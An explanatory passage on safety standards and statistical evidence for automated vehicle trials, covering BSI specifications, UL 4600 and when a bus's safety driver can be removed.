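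The British standards body, BSI, has turned similar ideas into requirements for trials, though its specifications do not have the force of law. BSI's *Assuring the safety of automated vehicle trials and testing* (2020), known as PAS 1881, required evidence that a safety driver had enough time to diagnose a problem and respond safely. The company also had to explain how it kept the driver effective and monitored their performance. If it supervised the vehicle remotely, it had to show that safety, awareness, control and response times were at least as good as with an alert driver at the wheel. Few remote operators supervising several vehicles each could meet that standard, although the vehicle could also satisfy it by reliably reaching a minimal risk condition without help.

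BSI has since revised the specification, most recently in March 2026. BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026) covers assuring that people can use overrides in emergencies and also take over before a situation becomes critical. It applies only where someone on board monitors the vehicle continuously and can intervene at once. An attendant who spends part of the trip helping passengers may not meet this condition.

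A companion guide, BSI's PAS 1884, *Safety Operators in Automated Vehicle Testing and Trialling* (2021), covers operator selection, training, skills tests and refreshers. It also considers vehicles with non-conventional controls, so it is relevant to attendants who use a joystick. Training records alone would not establish any of the probabilities in the rescue formula, but a skills test with surprise faults could.

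UL 4600, an American standard, gives guidance on safety cases for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It calls for a well-supported argument and does not set a pass mark for driving performance. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) proposes building the safety argument alongside the vehicle. It cites both the 2023 edition of UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 specification on designing and testing safe automated driving.

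Companies still rely heavily on judgement. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine specialists from nine companies in six countries about how they decide when they have tested enough. The specialists combined requirements, measurements, mileage and engineering experience, and time and money also influenced how much they tested. None reported a generally effective way to define "safe enough". The sample is small and the researchers already had contacts with most of the participants, but companies with a simple threshold would have had little reason to hide it.

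### Evidence for removing the person

Without a person, the probability of rescue in the formula is zero, so the remaining rate of dangerous events equals the failure rate. The operator has to show that this rate is acceptable.

A good record with a safety driver on board does not show that a vehicle would be safe enough without one. Suppose that two buses each have one unrescued failure per 25,000 km. The first has a failure every 10,000 km, and its driver catches 60 percent of them. The second has a failure every 1,250 km, and its driver catches 95 percent. Without their drivers, the first bus would have 2.5 times as many unrescued failures and the second 20 times as many. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* argues that a test does not inherently endanger the public if the car and its driver together perform well enough. That is a reasonable standard for allowing a test to continue, but meeting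 it does not show that the driver can be removed.

A low number of interventions is no better as evidence, because it can reflect an easy route or an inattentive driver as well as a good driving system. Suppose a bus covers 100,000 km without an intervention. If its driver would have caught every dangerous failure, the true rate of such failures could still be as high as one per 33,000 km, at 95 percent confidence. If the driver would have caught only one in ten, and the others happened to end harmlessly, the rate could be as high as one per 3,300 km. Zhao and colleagues add that judging companies by the number of interventions encourages them to reduce interventions instead of danger.

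An operator also can't assume that a falling number of interventions will keep falling. Zhao and colleagues note that a software update can make a vehicle worse even if most earlier updates improved it, and a statistical trend won't reveal this until the next failure. An operator who relies on evidence from older software therefore needs to explain why it still applies to the version that will drive alone.

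Accident-free mileage is more direct evidence, but a few buses cannot cover enough distance to provide it. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) puts the rate for human drivers at no more than about one fatal accident per 250 million km. By the same rule of three, a driving system would need about 750 million km without a fatal accident to show that it is at least as safe. A single bus driving day and night at 40 km/h would take more than 2,000 years to cover that distance.

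Other evidence can reduce that distance. Zhao and colleagues combine road tests with what engineers can justify believing beforehand. If engineers have good grounds to be 90 percent confident that fatal failures are at least 100 times rarer than the limit, the method requires about 190 million km for 95 percent confidence, which is still far too long for one bus. The manufacturer's own expectations are not sufficient grounds for the 90 percent figure. A simple, separate safety system that stops the vehicle could provide them, if engineers can verify it by conventional methods.

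An operator can also test specific situations. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a table of test cases with a pass or fail for each, and compares the driving system with a competent, careful human in the same scenario. For a bus on a fixed route, the cases should include every dangerous failure that a safety driver has caught on that route. The engineers should be able to show that the current software handles each one without help. They also need to check that the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition when they disconnect a sensor, the data link or a computer.

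*Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) proposes basing the deployment decision on a combination of testing, engineering rigour, feedback from operation and an open safety culture. This is less precise than a mileage target but more realistic for rare accidents. The use of feedback is also a reason for the operator to start with one vehicle on the easiest part of the route, and to agree in advance which events would require the driver to return to the seat.

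An operator may also have a case for removing a person who does more harm than good. MITRE (2021), a US research organisation, warns that systems relying on human fallback might be more dangerous than fully automated ones. The rescue formula leaves out accidents that the person causes, for example by braking needlessly or steering the wrong way. Suppose a driving system has one dangerous failure per million km and its safety driver catches 30 percent of them, preventing one dangerous event every 3.3 million km. If the driver also causes one every 2 million km, the vehicle is safer without them. To make this argument, an operator has to count harmful interventions as carefully as successful ones, and it still has to show that one failure per million km is acceptable.
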